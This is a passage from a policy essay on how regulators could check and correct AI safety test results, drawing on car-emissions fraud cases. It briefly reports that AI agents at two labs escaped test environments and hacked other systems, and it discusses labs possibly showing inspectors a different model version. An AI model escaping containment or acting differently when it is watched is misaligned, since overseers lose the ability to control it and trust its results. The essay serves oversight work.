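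These maximum fines differ enormously for a large company. Suppose a lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue would gain $100 million by avoiding a delay. California's $1 million fine alone would not deter it even if detection were certain. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of detection were above about 7 percent. The lab might also lose far more than $1 million in business if a court found that it had lied about biological weapons, but California's fine itself would add little deterrence.

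Enforcement has barely begun, and no company seems to have been fined yet for a false statement about an AI safety test. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would reportedly concern how the companies contain and test their models, not whether they falsified results. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may lack power over the stage when a lab learns most about a model's dangers.

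In December 2026, the policy publication Transformer compared three US federal proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

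The MONITOR Act would be the most like type approval. Japan's experience shows that approval gives a government a powerful sanction but doesn't ensure that test results are true. Daihatsu, Hino and Toyota all had approvals for the products in these cases.

### Checking AI tests as inspectors check cars

A regulator could copy the EPA by testing the model the public uses. It could buy access through an ordinary account, without telling the lab, and check whether the model's scores match those in the system card. Secrecy matters because a lab could in principle give a known government account a different version, just as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when they recognized official tests. This method works well for testing a model's safeguards. To test dangerous capabilities, the regulator would need the lab to provide the version without safeguards and proof that it was the same underlying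 model.

Inspectors could also arrive without notice and choose 59 test runs from the lab's logs. For each run, they would compare the original answers with the published score and ask why the lab had excluded any missing attempts. This requires staff who understand the tests, and governments struggle to match the salaries that labs pay such people. A regulator with few experts should use them mainly on results close to a threshold, where a small error could change the decision, and on labs with past violations. It should also do some random checks on everyone else, so that labs with good reputations can't assume they won't be inspected.

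### Correcting a wrong AI test result

Sooner or later, a lab will find that an important test result was wrong, most likely because of an honest mistake. Existing laws give it little guidance, and neither SB 53 nor Europe's code of practice sets out the whole process for correcting the result. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but a mistaken score does not clearly count as one. Companies that sign the European code are expected to update their report to the regulator when they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds.

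Once a lab has good reason to suspect an error that could change a finding about a capability threshold, it should first tell the regulator and its outside evaluators, within a few working days. It should not wait until it knows the cause, because investigations can take months, as Hino's and Toyota's did. Soon afterward, it should tell customers who rely on the result, such as a company that has built the model into its own product. It can report smaller errors in a public list every few months, so that urgent notices stay rare enough for people to read them.

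Until a new test is complete, the lab should treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. This is equivalent to stopping shipments, but it can be much less disruptive. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the filters for every user within hours, or limit certain biology questions to approved researchers, while the rest of the service continues. Legitimate scientists will lose some useful help, and some of these precautions will prove unnecessary, as most of the Japanese ones did. A lab that has published a model's weights cannot impose these restrictions because it cannot recall the copies, so a lab that plans to publish weights should have the decisive tests repeated first.

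People who did not run the original test should do the retest, using the stored copy of the same model. They should run the test once as the lab first ran it and once with the error corrected, to show how much the error changed the result. An outside evaluator should decide when the retest is finished, because the lab will be in a hurry to lift the extra safeguards and a rushed retest could repeat the original mistake.

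The lab then has to find every later decision that relied on the wrong figure. Hino's engineers spent a decade improving on a false fuel economy figure. Labs take a similar risk when they judge a new model partly by how little it differs from the last one, as Anthropic did when it compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. If the older model's score was too low, each successor may look safe because of the same error. The successors need retests too, even if their own tests contained no mistakes.

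A lab that corrects a test result should publish the old and new results together, with the cause of the error, the date someone found it, and whether the correct figure would have changed the release decision. It should keep the original system card available, with a prominent link to the correction. If the lab does not yet know whether someone falsified the result, it should say so and let an outside investigator find out. A regulator can encourage prompt corrections by fining a lab little or nothing for an honest error it reports itself, and much more for an error it knew about and left uncorrected.
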